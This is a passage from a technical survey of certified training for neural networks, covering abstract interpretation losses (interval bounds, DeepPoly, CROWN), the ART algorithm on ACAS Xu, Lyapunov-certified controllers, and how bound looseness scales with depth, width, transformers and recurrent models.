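| Neuron | Centre | Radius | Interval |
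|---|---|---|---|
| v | 2.5 | 2.5 | [0, 5] |
| θ | 1.5 | 1 | [0.5, 2.5] |
| p₁ | 3.25 | 3 | [0.25, 6.25] |
| p₂ | 1 | 3.5 | [−2.5, 4.5] |
| q₁ | 3.25 | 3 | [0.25, 6.25] |
| q₂ | 2.25 | 2.25 | [0, 4.5] |
| y₁ | 1 | 5.25 | [−4.25, 6.25] |
| y₂ | 3.875 | 3.75 | [0.125, 7.625] |

According to these intervals, y₂ − y₁ is at most 7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875.

The network is small enough to find the true maximum by hand. Since p₁ is always positive, q₁ = p₁, and y₂ − y₁ = 2q₂ − 0.5q₁. When v is greater than θ, this difference equals 1.5v − 2.25θ, which reaches its maximum of 6.375 at v = 5 and θ = 0.5. When v is at most θ, the difference is negative. The interval bound therefore exceeds the true maximum by 5.5.

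The excess arises because a box does not record how neurons depend on one another. y₁ could reach −4.25 only if q₁ were 0.25, which happens only at v = 0, and q₂ were 4.5, which happens only at v = 5.

### From a bound to a loss

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) turned such bounds into a training objective. The rules for computing these bounds consist of multiplications, additions and maxima, so the bounds are differentiable with respect to the weights almost everywhere. The paper's system, DiffAI, trained networks to be provably robust to small changes in the input. A follow-up, *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019), added a language for combining abstract and ordinary losses with arbitrary specifications. Lin and colleagues focused on specifications that cover large regions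 of the input space, such as those of ACAS Xu.

Their loss starts from a distance. For an output y and a postcondition Q, dist(y, Q) is zero when y satisfies Q and grows as y moves away from the permitted set. For the car it is max(0, (y₂ − y₁)/√2), the ordinary distance to the line y₁ = y₂. An "and" takes the larger of two distances and an "or" takes the smaller. If S(w) is the set that abstract interpretation returns for the inputs satisfying P, the abstract loss is

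L(w) = max over y in S(w) of dist(y, Q).

For the untrained car network, it is 11.875/√2, or about 8.4.

A loss of zero proves that the network meets the specification. Let x be any input that satisfies P. Because the analysis is sound, f_w(x) belongs to S(w), so its distance from Q is at most L(w) = 0. Distances are never negative, so this distance is zero and f_w(x) satisfies Q. Since x can be any input that satisfies P, the proof covers all of them, including those unlike any training example.

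The car's rule requires the strict inequality y₁ > y₂, but the distance is already zero when the two scores are equal. If the network is instead trained for y₁ ≥ y₂ + 0.001, or with any other small positive margin, a distance of zero implies y₁ > y₂.

An "or" can also make a property harder to prove. The maximum over a box of the smaller of two distances is hard to compute, so a program can use the smaller of the two maxima as a safe upper bound. Under φ₃, the ACAS Xu property that forbids "clear of conflict" in a head-on approach, this bound is zero only if one particular turn scores at least as high as "clear of conflict" throughout the box. A network that rightly prefers a left turn in one half of the box and a right turn in the other could fail the test.

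A positive abstract loss doesn't show that the network violates its specification. The loss combines any real violation with the analysis's overestimate, which depends on how the network computes its function. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), one can always rewrite a network so that abstract interpretation becomes very imprecise. For instance, one neuron could compute 2x, another x, and a third their difference. The output is x, but for x between −1 and 1 the interval rules return [−3, 3].

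Training on the abstract loss can reduce both the violation and the excess. Suppose that the loss for the car is simply the bound on y₂ − y₁, and that one gradient step of size 0.01 changes only the four output weights. The output layer becomes

y₁ = 1.0025q₁ − 0.955q₂ and y₂ = 0.4375q₁ + 0.955q₂.

The bound falls from 11.875 to 11.079, and the true maximum from 6.375 to 5.629. No training example was involved in this step.

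### Splitting the input region

Smaller boxes give tighter bounds. Cutting the car's input region in half along both v and θ gives four boxes, and the same untrained network produces these bounds on y₂ − y₁:

| v | θ | Interval bound | True maximum | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | 5.375 | 2.625 | 2.75 |
| [0, 2.5] | [1.5, 2.5] | 3.125 | 0.375 | 2.75 |
| [2.5, 5] | [0.5, 1.5] | 9.125 | 6.375 | 2.75 |
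| [2.5, 5] | [1.5, 2.5] | 6.875 | 4.125 | 2.75 |

The overall bound is now 9.125, and the excess has halved from 5.5 to 2.75. Splitting remains sound as long as the boxes cover the whole region, because every permitted input then lies in a box with its own proof. But splitting can't prove a false property. Even with millions of boxes, the bound for this network would stay at or above 6.375, so the weights have to change as well.

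ART (Abstraction Refinement-guided Training), the algorithm of Lin and colleagues, alternates between changing the weights and splitting the boxes. Each round works as follows:

1. Compute the abstract loss of every box and add them up to get the safety loss. Compute the ordinary accuracy loss on the training data.
2. If the safety loss is zero and the accuracy loss is below a chosen limit, stop and return the network.
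3. Otherwise, take a gradient step on the sum of the two losses.
4. Select the k boxes with the largest abstract losses. Cut each in half along one input dimension, chosen by multiplying the box's width in each dimension by an estimate of how strongly the loss depends on it.
5. Start the next round with the new boxes and weights.

The accuracy limit in step 2 rules out networks that are safe but useless, such as one that reports every object. The proof depends on the order of the steps, because the algorithm returns exactly the weights for which it has just computed a safety loss of zero. On the car example, with a step size of 0.01, the largest abstract loss reached zero after 11 rounds, when the algorithm had split the region into 76 boxes.

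Splitting focuses on the boxes with the largest losses, but a large loss may come from a real violation or from imprecision. Splitting also adds boxes, which increases the computation in every later round.

### Bounds that keep track of dependence

A relational domain is a form of abstract interpretation that records how neurons depend on one another. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds each neuron above and below with numbers, as in a box, and also with linear expressions in earlier neurons. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes DeepPoly as faster than the general domain of polyhedra, and more precise on neural networks than several other relational domains.

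DeepPoly represents linear layers exactly. It is also exact for a ReLU whose input is certainly positive or certainly negative. If the input p can have either sign, with l < 0 < u, DeepPoly bounds the output q from above by the straight line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

q ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l).

For the lower bound, it uses either q ≥ 0 or q ≥ p, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) points out that a ReLU network's over-approximation comes from these uncertain neurons.

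To bound an output, DeepPoly substitutes the linear expressions backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. In the car network only p₂ is uncertain, and its interval [−2.5, 4.5] gives q₂ ≤ (9/14)(p₂ + 2.5). Substituting this into the difference of the scores gives

y₂ − y₁ = 2q₂ − 0.5q₁ ≤ (9/7)(p₂ + 2.5) − 0.5p₁ = (11/14)v − (43/28)θ + 45/14.

The right-hand side is largest at v = 5 and θ = 0.5, where it equals 6.375. This is the true maximum, so DeepPoly removes the whole excess without any splitting. The exact match is partly luck, because the straight line happens to touch the ReLU's graph at p₂ = 4.5, the value of p₂ at the worst input.

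Part of the improvement comes from bounding the difference as one expression instead of bounding y₁ and y₂ separately. Doing this with intervals also lowers their bound from 11.875 to 2 × 4.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 8.875, since q₁ ≥ 0.25 and q₂ ≤ 4.5. If DeepPoly bounded y₁ and y₂ separately, its result would be about 8.16.

The extra precision takes more computation. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) identifies backward substitution as the main bottleneck. IBP avoids this step, which is partly why Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues could use intervals to train larger image classifiers in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019). Interval bounds get looser as networks grow, but they can still train good networks.

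### What ART achieved in 2020

Lin and colleagues used DeepPoly in all their experiments. The original training data for ACAS Xu are not public, so they drew 10,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs at random from the state space and labelled them with the original networks' advisories. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with the original networks, not with the lookup table. Training ran for up to 100 epochs, with at most 200 boxes split in each.

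| Networks | Splitting | Proved safe | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 reported unsafe | Yes | 100% | 96.10% | 90.38% |
| 36 reported unsafe | No | 94.44% | 94.45% | 87.88% |
| 9 reported safe | Yes | 100% | 96.25% | 93.82% |
| 9 reported safe | No | 88.89% | 94.29% | 86.32% |

The networks reported as safe give the fairer measure of how much training for safety reduces accuracy, because an unsafe network's labels may themselves break the specification. Even for these, the retrained networks differed from the originals on almost 4 per cent of test inputs on average. Training took 69 seconds per network with splitting and 58 seconds without.

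Splitting made a larger difference on the Collision Detection benchmark, where it raised the number of properties ART proved from 420 to 481 out of 500, and accuracy from 86.3 to 96.83 per cent. The original network was 99.87 per cent accurate. ART's total loss never reached zero here, but the 481 proofs are valid because each property has its own loss, and a loss of zero proves that property. The other 19 properties may be false for the trained network, or they may be true but the analysis is too imprecise to prove them.

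### Why the loss may never reach zero

ART guarantees the property only if the loss reaches zero, and nothing in the algorithm ensures that it does. As with an ordinary penalty, the accuracy loss may favour weights that produce forbidden answers, or gradient descent may settle in a local minimum. The loss may also stay above zero when the network already satisfies the specification, because the boxes are still too coarse to prove it.

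Splitting can fix only the last of these problems. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeatedly splitting the whole region into ever smaller boxes drives a loss of the same kind to zero, provided that the network satisfies its constraints strictly, with no equalities, and the bounds become exact as the boxes shrink. The theorem assumes that the network already has suitable weights, so it does not establish whether gradient descent will find them.

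Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, cite the lack of guaranteed convergence in ART and propose a search that does not use gradients. They give a logic solver the formula "there are weights such that, for every permitted input, the output is allowed", and let it change a few weights of an existing network. Any weights the solver finds are proven to satisfy the formula. This problem is harder than checking fixed weights because the solver has to handle "there are" and "for every" together. Their method works only for networks with up to a few hundred parameters, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000.

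### Successors in control

Much of the recent work on training for properties other than robustness concerns controllers. A controller's specification usually must hold over a whole region of states, and many physical systems have few enough state variables that splitting the region is practical. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) recommends the same basic method as ART, which is to train on boxes that cover the region and split those whose bounds stay too loose.

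*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If every step of the controlled system lowers V by at least a fixed proportion and keeps the state inside the region under study, the system settles at the target from any starting point where V is below a threshold. Training could satisfy this condition trivially by making V so large that almost no state falls below the threshold, so an extra loss term penalises networks when too few sampled states fall below it.

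Their largest test was a drone moving in a vertical plane, whose controller receives sensor readings instead of the true state. The problem has eight input dimensions. Training began with 44,032 boxes and ended with 20.4 million, of which 94.0 per cent had proofs. An external verifier, α,β-CROWN, then split the unproved boxes further and completed the proof in 0.8 hours. The previous best method, which retrained on counterexamples, took 8.9 hours to verify a region of guaranteed stability 164 times smaller. The larger region still covers only about 0.1 per cent of the states under study, a figure calculated from the published volumes. The guarantee also depends on the external verifier, because the training loss did not reach zero.

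In Kong and colleagues' Hard-SAT method, a loss of zero is a proof. They study randomly disturbed systems that should reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. A network V serves as the certificate if it meets four conditions: it is never negative, it is at most 1 on the starting states, it is at least β on the unsafe states, and its expected value falls along the system's path until the system reaches the goal or an unsafe state. The probability of reaching the goal safely is then at least 1 − 1/β, so β = 20 guarantees at least 95 per cent. Training bounds each condition on every box of states, splits the worst boxes and merges neighbouring boxes that satisfy a condition by a wide margin.

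The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of dimensions. For one family of test systems, Hard-SAT needed 607 boxes and 14 seconds in two dimensions, but 342,208 boxes and almost 32 hours in five. For ten dimensions, the researchers switched to random sampling, which took seconds. Like testing on fresh inputs, sampling gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof, so the conditions can fail on a small set of states.

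*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) avoids this growth for monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. Many models of road traffic are monotone. The paper uses a certificate network that is also monotone for all permitted weights, so its highest value on a box is always at the top corner and its lowest at the bottom corner. Evaluating the network at these two corners replaces the whole interval calculation, and the network itself adds no excess to the bounds.

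Their certificate B must be low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones, and the system must never move from a state where B is at most some level δ to one where B is above δ. To check the last condition on a box, the program evaluates B at the bottom corner. If the result is at most δ, it queries a simulator for the state that follows the top corner and checks that B is at most δ there too. Because of monotonicity, the condition then holds for every state in the box. As in ART, a total loss of zero is a proof, but the researchers state that convergence to zero is not guaranteed.

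In one test, the method proved that no segment of a 1,000-segment road network would exceed its density limit, using 151,001 simulator queries and about nine minutes of training. On another family of systems, the number of queries rose from 9 in two dimensions to 107 in 100 dimensions, while two earlier methods failed in three or more dimensions. The number of queries grows this slowly only if the number of boxes stays fixed as dimensions are added. The method also requires that an unsafe state remain unsafe when any of its variables increases. The designer must know from the physics that the system is monotone, because a finite number of simulator queries cannot establish it.

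## What happens to interval and other abstract losses as networks grow?

As a network grows, bounds on its outputs take more time and memory to compute. The bounds can also become looser, which makes it harder for an abstract loss to reach zero. Faster hardware and software help only with the first problem, because they still compute the same bounds.

### Time and memory

At any network size, IBP takes about twice the computation of an ordinary run, or 2h² multiplications for a layer with h inputs and h outputs. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) treats the weights as intervals too, to bound the effect of tampering with the training data. According to the paper, each interval operation then takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary one.

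DeepPoly and its close relative CROWN require far more computation than IBP because they use backward substitution. They first need a lower and an upper bound on the input of every ReLU, which takes a separate backward pass for each hidden layer. A pass that starts from h neurons multiplies an h × h matrix of coefficients by the weight matrix of every earlier layer, and each product takes h³ multiplications. With L layers there are about L²/2 of these products, so the total is roughly L²h³/2, compared with 2Lh² for IBP. Doubling the width multiplies the work by four for IBP and by eight for DeepPoly, while doubling the depth multiplies it by two and by four, respectively.

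A compromise named CROWN-IBP takes the bounds on hidden neurons from IBP and makes a single backward pass, from the output scores. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, timed all three methods on the same GPU with their program Scepter. The times are in milliseconds per image:

| Network | ReLU neurons | IBP | CROWN-IBP | DeepPoly | DeepPoly ÷ IBP |
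|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 110 | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 1.8 |
| Six layers of 500 | 3,000 | 0.044 | 0.070 | 0.66 | 15 |
| ResNet18 | 558,080 | 79 | 86 | 8,017 | 102 |
| ResNet34 | 967,680 | 117 | 132 | 45,465 | 389 |
| ResNet50 | 2,940,928 | 129 | 156 | 189,889 | 1,472 |
| VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | 2,381 | 2,396 | 908,540 | 382 |

DeepPoly takes about 15 minutes to analyze a single image on VGG-16, and IBP takes 2.4 seconds. Training would repeat this analysis for every image in every epoch. At the measured speed, one pass of ResNet34 over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take 26 days with DeepPoly and a little over an hour and a half with IBP, not counting the time to compute gradients. Scepter is still a clear advance, because none of the other DeepPoly programs that Singh and colleagues tried could finish ResNet50 or VGG-16.

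For small networks with few inputs, the precise bounds are practical to compute, and computing them faster lets splitting settle more properties in the same time. Singh and colleagues ran the same splitting procedure on 80 stability properties of a drone controller, using two programs for computing DeepPoly bounds, Scepter and the widely used library auto_LiRPA. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million boxes per second and settled all 80 properties within 19 seconds each. auto_LiRPA settled 12 within 25 seconds.

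Memory can limit network size before running time does. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) estimates that CROWN must store about (L + C)h² numbers, where C is the number of coefficient matrices held in memory at once. In the paper's test, a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons had about 4 GB of weights, but CROWN's memory use peaked at 26.8 GB.

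Two ways of splitting the work between two GPUs were tested. Splitting only the weights left the bounds identical and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent. Splitting the coefficient matrices as well halved peak memory, but in deeper networks the program then had to use IBP for some hidden neurons. The resulting loss of precision grew steeply with depth. For digit classifiers of width 256, the lower bounds changed by less than a millionth with two layers, by up to 5.6 with four and by up to 792 with six.

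### Many classes

The backward pass of CROWN-IBP starts from one row of coefficients per class, so it takes more computation as the number of classes grows. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) removed this dependence with a technique called loss fusion. The usual classification loss is the logarithm of a sum with one term per class. Loss fusion treats that sum as the network's only output and bounds it directly, so the backward pass needs one row of coefficients instead of one per class.

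On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a seven-layer network took 12 seconds per epoch with ordinary training, 22 with IBP, 56 with CROWN-IBP and 33 with loss fusion. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, CROWN-IBP ran out of memory on four GPUs, while loss fusion took 2.9 times as long as ordinary training.

Loss fusion allowed Xu and colleagues to train on a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. The resulting network classified 16.2 per cent of test images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 8.7 per cent for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. An earlier network trained with plain IBP had reached 16.0 per cent accuracy and 6.1 per cent certified accuracy. DiffAI, the 2018 system of Mirman and colleagues, used an abstract loss to train the ResNet34 in the table above, which has close to a million neurons. Computing an abstract loss for a large network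 has therefore been possible for years, but the ImageNet result shows that a program may be able to prove little about the trained network.

### Lost cancellations

IBP needs the least computation of these methods, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places it at the core of all recent leading methods for certified training, so the looseness of its bounds matters most. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) derived how this looseness depends on a network's size, starting with networks that have no ReLUs or bias terms.

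Such a network computes f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_1 x. Let every input entry change by up to ε. The product W_L ⋯ W_1 is itself a single matrix, and the interval rule for one linear layer is exact for each output. The smallest box that contains all the outputs therefore has radius

|W_L ⋯ W_1| ε,

where ε stands for a vector with this value in every entry. IBP applies the rule one layer at a time and returns

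|W_L| ⋯ |W_1| ε.

The first formula multiplies the matrices before dropping the minus signs, so positive and negative terms can cancel, while the second drops the minus signs first, so nothing cancels. If a network computes x as 2x − x, for example, and x lies between −1 and 1, the best radius is 1 but the IBP radius is 2 + 1 = 3. Tightness, the width of the best box divided by the width of the IBP box, is therefore 1/3.

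Training starts from random weights, for which most terms cancel. Consider two layers with d neurons between them, whose weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Each entry of W_2W_1 is a sum of d products with random signs. Its expected size is about √(2/π) · √d · σ₁σ₂. IBP adds up the sizes of the d products instead, and their expected total is (2/π) · d · σ₁σ₂. The ratio is √(π/(2d)), which falls in proportion to 1/√d. The exact formula of Mao and colleagues for the ratio of the expected widths is

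τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Tightness is 0.79 for a width of 2, 0.125 for 100 and 0.056 for 500. In other words, IBP's box for a two-layer network of width 500 is about 18 times too wide.

Depth does more damage. For L layers whose narrowest inner width is d, Mao and colleagues prove that tightness at the start of training is at most

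τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋,

where ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. With six layers and a width of 500, this is 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so the IBP box is at least 5,700 times too wide. The true figure is much worse. In wide networks, the averaging argument above applies to each of the five inner layers, which gives a tightness of about 0.056⁵. That corresponds to a box nearly two million times too wide.

Smaller starting weights don't improve the tightness, because they shrink both boxes by the same factor. An initialisation that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2021 keeps the IBP box the same size from layer to layer, but it doesn't change the tightness either. ReLUs help a little because, with random weights, about half the neurons output zero, so a wide layer behaves like one of half the width. Mao and colleagues prove that this raises the tightness of a wide two-layer network by a factor of √2, to about 0.08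 for a width of 500.

They have since formalised all the theorems and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorems mostly concern linear networks, so the case for applying them to deep ReLU networks rests on experiments. To measure tightness in ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues fix which neurons are on at a given input, delete the others and apply the two radius formulas. On a small digit classifier, the result was within 0.5 per cent of an exact calculation for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, and within 2.2 per cent at 0.1.

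### What tight bounds require of the weights

Training on an IBP loss raises tightness, because the loss depends on the radius of the IBP box, |W_L| ⋯ |W_1| ε. Gradient descent can shrink this radius without changing the best box by removing pairs of positive and negative terms that cancel each other.

Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks. A small gradient step on the part of the loss caused by the perturbation never lowers tightness if the entries of |W_L ⋯ W_1| are much less sensitive to the weights, relative to their size, than the matching entries of |W_L| ⋯ |W_1|. That condition is close to the conclusion, so their experiments are stronger evidence. They trained small classifiers on CIFAR-10 for perturbations between 0.00001 and 0.05. Tightness rose with perturbation size under IBP training, reaching 0.98, but barely changed under adversarial training.

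Near-exact bounds severely restrict what a network can compute. In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if, for each input j and output i, all paths from j to i through the hidden neurons have the same sign. When this holds and no weight is zero, the sign of entry (i, j) of W_2W_1 is the sign of the weight from j to k times the sign of the weight from k to i, for any hidden neuron k. So if two inputs push one output in the same direction as each other, they also do so for every other output. Such a classifier could not use one feature as evidence for both cats and dogs, and another as evidence for cats but against dogs.

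For a d × d product, a designer can choose the signs in one row and one column, and these fix all the others. Only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are therefore free, or 999 of 250,000 when d = 500. Networks with no negative weights always meet the condition, but they can represent only monotone functions, which never fall when an input rises. Such functions suit the road-traffic systems of Alavi and colleagues, but few classification tasks.

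Training with abstract losses lowers accuracy. The next table gives the accuracy and certified accuracy, in percent, of five training methods on CIFAR-10, all with the same four-layer network. Adversarial training uses no bounds. COLT combines adversarial training with bounds tighter than intervals. IBP-R adds a mild penalty based on interval bounds. SABR computes interval bounds on a small box around a bad input found by a search, and IBP computes them on the whole box of permitted changes.

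| Training method | Accuracy, 2/255 | Tightness | Certified | Accuracy, 8/255 | Tightness | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 81.2 | 0.001 | – | 69.3 | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 78.4 | 0.009 | 60.7 | 51.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 78.2 | 0.033 | 62.0 | 51.4 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

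At both perturbation sizes, every increase in tightness comes with a drop in accuracy. For changes of up to 2/255, however, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy with a tightness of only 0.033, so a network can be provably robust without tight interval bounds. The proof then has to come from a more precise external verifier, which Mao and colleagues used for their certified accuracies. For changes of up to 8/255, the two methods with near-exact bounds have the highest certified accuracy.

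The methods in the table differ in more than tightness, and the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications. Mao and colleagues ran a cleaner test by varying only one setting of SABR, the size of the small box relative to the full one. SABR is the same as IBP when the box is full size. As they shrank the box, tightness fell sharply, and both ordinary and certified accuracy improved until the box was 0.4 times the full size, where tightness dropped below 0.5. IBP training had therefore made the bounds tighter than necessary, which reduced accuracy.

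SABR does not help a designer who wants the training loss itself to serve as the proof. Its loss leaves out most of the permitted input changes, so a low loss does not prove that the network handles all of them correctly.

### Adding layers or neurons

Extra layers normally let a network fit its training data better, but with an IBP loss this holds only up to a point. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell. Because these were training images, overfitting cannot explain the fall. Tightness dropped rapidly up to seven layers and rose again beyond that. This is probably because deeper networks start with such loose bounds that training has to restrict the weights more heavily to compensate. The most popular network in certified training also has seven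 layers.

Increasing width causes fewer problems than increasing depth. When Mao and colleagues varied the width of the seven-layer network from half to 16 times the standard, the certified share of training images kept rising, though by less each time. This fits the theory, in which tightness falls only in proportion to 1/√d as the width d grows, while each extra layer multiplies the loss of tightness.

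Abstract losses favour wide layers for a second reason. If images with d pixels vary in only k independent ways, a linear layer with k neurons can compress them and a second layer can restore them perfectly. But the same two layers enlarge a box of permitted changes. For random directions and large d, Mao and colleagues show that the IBP radius grows by a factor of about 2k/π and the best possible radius by about √(2k/π). With k = 100, these factors are 64 and 8. A layer with d neurons can pass the box on unchanged. Narrowing the layer can therefore increase an abstract loss even when it doesn't affect an ordinary one.

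On test images, the gains from width are modest. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent for the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Permitted change | Standard width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 55.85 | 56.18 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 62.84 | 63.28 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 60.87 | 62.03 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 34.17 | 33.98 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 34.12 | 34.95 |

Mao and colleagues write that greater width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but their figures include a small drop for IBP at 8/255. They also point out that improvements of this size match several years of progress in training methods. Still, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, which is a large increase for a gain of about one percentage point or less.

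### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, add operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Xu and colleagues trained a small one to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and required its answer to stay the same when up to six words were replaced with synonyms. After ordinary training, the network was 82.0 per cent accurate, but interval bounds could prove the property for only 0.6 per cent of test sentences and the best linear bounds for 38.7 per cent. Training on an abstract loss lowered accuracy to 78.5 per cent and raised the proved share to 77.4 per cent. This drop in accuracy is much smaller than the drop for image classifiers. One difference is that each word has a short list of synonyms, whereas every pixel of an image can change at once.

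Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, limits how far bounds can grow with depth. It shifts and rescales the d values that represent a token (a word or part of a word) so that their mean is zero and their mean square is one. No value can then exceed √(d − 1) in size. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which computes bounds for trained transformers up to the scale of GPT-2, uses this fact to cap the width of the bounds in every layer. The cap stops the bounds from growing indefinitely with depth but doesn't make them informative. With d = 768, the bounds on each normalised value may still run from −27.7 to 27.7, however small the change to the input.

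### Texts of any length

The input to a text model can also grow. A recurrent model reads one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size, so it applies the same layer 10,000 times for a text of 10,000 tokens. For interval bounds, this resembles a network with 10,000 layers.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, asked which recurrent models keep useful interval bounds in this situation. They write the update of the state h as

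h_t = T_t h_{t−1} + u_t,

where u_t is what token t contributes. If the matrices T_t are known and u_s is uncertain by a radius r_s, the best box for h_t has radius Σ_s |T_t ⋯ T_{s+1}| r_s, while IBP gives Σ_s |T_t| ⋯ |T_{s+1}| r_s. These are the two formulas of Mao and colleagues again, with time steps in place of layers.

In Mamba, a state-space model, the two sums are equal. Each entry of the state has its own decay factor between 0 and 1 and does not mix with the others, so T_t is a diagonal matrix without negative entries. If the factor is always 0.9 and each token adds an uncertainty of 0.1, the radius approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 and never exceeds it, however long the text. In practice, Mamba computes the decay factors from the tokens, so they are uncertain too. Xie and Alanwar prove that, given an interval for each factor and each contribution, the repeated updates do not loosen the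 bounds any further.

Their experiments support this. They trained ten models of this type on film reviews and placed up to 4,096 tokens of neutral text before each review. To measure looseness, they divided the loss of margin that IBP computes for tiny perturbations by the true first-order loss. Between 256 and 4,096 added tokens, the median looseness changed only by factors between 0.69 and 1.06. But it was high at every length, from about 500 to 178,000, because the intervals for the factors and contributions were already loose. It was about 2 or less in models that had undergone certified training, because training on the bounds made them tight, as in image classifiers.

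Other state-space models rotate their state, which makes interval bounds loose. The smallest axis-aligned box around a square turned by 45 degrees has sides √2 times as long as the square's. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two state entries, in which each step turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.849. The IBP box therefore grows by a factor of 0.849 × √2 ≈ 1.2 per step while the true state shrinks. For inputs uncertain by ε, the true state stays within 4.7ε of zero, but after 50 steps the IBP box has a radius of about 22,700ε.

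In two trained models of this kind, the interval looseness was about 10⁶⁵ on the reviews alone. With 1,024 or more tokens of added text, the bounds exceeded the largest number the computer could store for almost every review. The models were stable, but the bounds diverged because the shape of the intervals did not suit the update. Disks are unchanged by rotation, and using them instead kept the looseness of the same models at about 5,000 to 6,000 for any length of text.

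LSTM and GRU cells, two older recurrent designs, cause a different problem. Their gates, which control how much of the state to keep, depend on the state itself, and their recurrent weights combine state entries with both positive and negative signs. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units in which the effect of any input dies away, but its interval box still grows to a width of at least 0.94 for any positive input uncertainty, however small.

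They found the same behaviour in LSTMs and GRUs after ordinary training. For a typical review, the true effect of a change shrank as the model processed more tokens, while the interval bound on that effect grew by 17 to 132 per cent per token. When the change was 128 or more tokens before the end, interval bounds could not certify even the smallest perturbation tested. CROWN still worked at 64 tokens, where interval bounds failed, but each bound took nearly three minutes to compute.

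### Training for texts longer than the training data

An abstract loss computed on short texts may not reflect a weakness that appears only in long ones. In Mamba and in a simpler design named minGRU, a state entry that forgets slowly also takes in little from each token. Suppose an entry keeps a fraction a of its value at each step and adds 1 − a times a quantity that is uncertain by ±1. After n tokens, the radius of the entry's interval is 1 − aⁿ. With a = 0.99999, this is 0.005 after 512 tokens but approaches 1 as the text gets longer. Training on 512-token reviews can therefore reduce the loss by making an entry forget more slowly, with no benefit for longer texts.

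To close this gap, Xie and Alanwar derived a bound that holds however many times a passage is repeated before the review, and added it to the training loss. They also set a minimum rate at which each state entry forgets earlier input. The specification required the model's verdict to stay the same when any words were replaced with synonyms. The minGRU-type models reached 83.7 per cent accuracy, and the specification was proved for every number of repetitions on 72.2 per cent of reviews, only 2.8 percentage points lower than for the reviews alone. Mamba kept 99 per cent of its proofs when repetitions were included, but two of its three training runs ended below 78 per cent accuracy.

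This success comes partly from the models forgetting earlier text. After 4,096 further words, the state of the minGRU-type models held no detectable trace of the review, so text that far back could hardly affect the answer. On a task that needs memory, the proofs survived without a large loss of memory only when the limit on forgetting was looser.

All these models have two layers of width 64, and the proofs mostly cover repeated text. For added text that repeats one neutral token any number of times, the method proved that the text could not change the verdict on 85.5 per cent of reviews for Mamba and 75.7 per cent for the minGRU-type models. For added text that combines eight different tokens in any order, the method proved this for no reviews.

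## Why do looser bounds often train better networks, and what accuracy results?

Looser bounds generally train better networks, even though tighter bounds prove more on a fixed network and add less overestimation to the loss. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, where they tested five kinds of bounds. They first ranked the bounds on one normally trained digit classifier, by the area under the curve of certified accuracy against perturbation size. Then they trained a network with each kind, for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and certified it with the same bounds.

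| Bounds | Area on a fixed network | Certified accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| DeepPoly (CROWN) | 3.36 | 70.2 |
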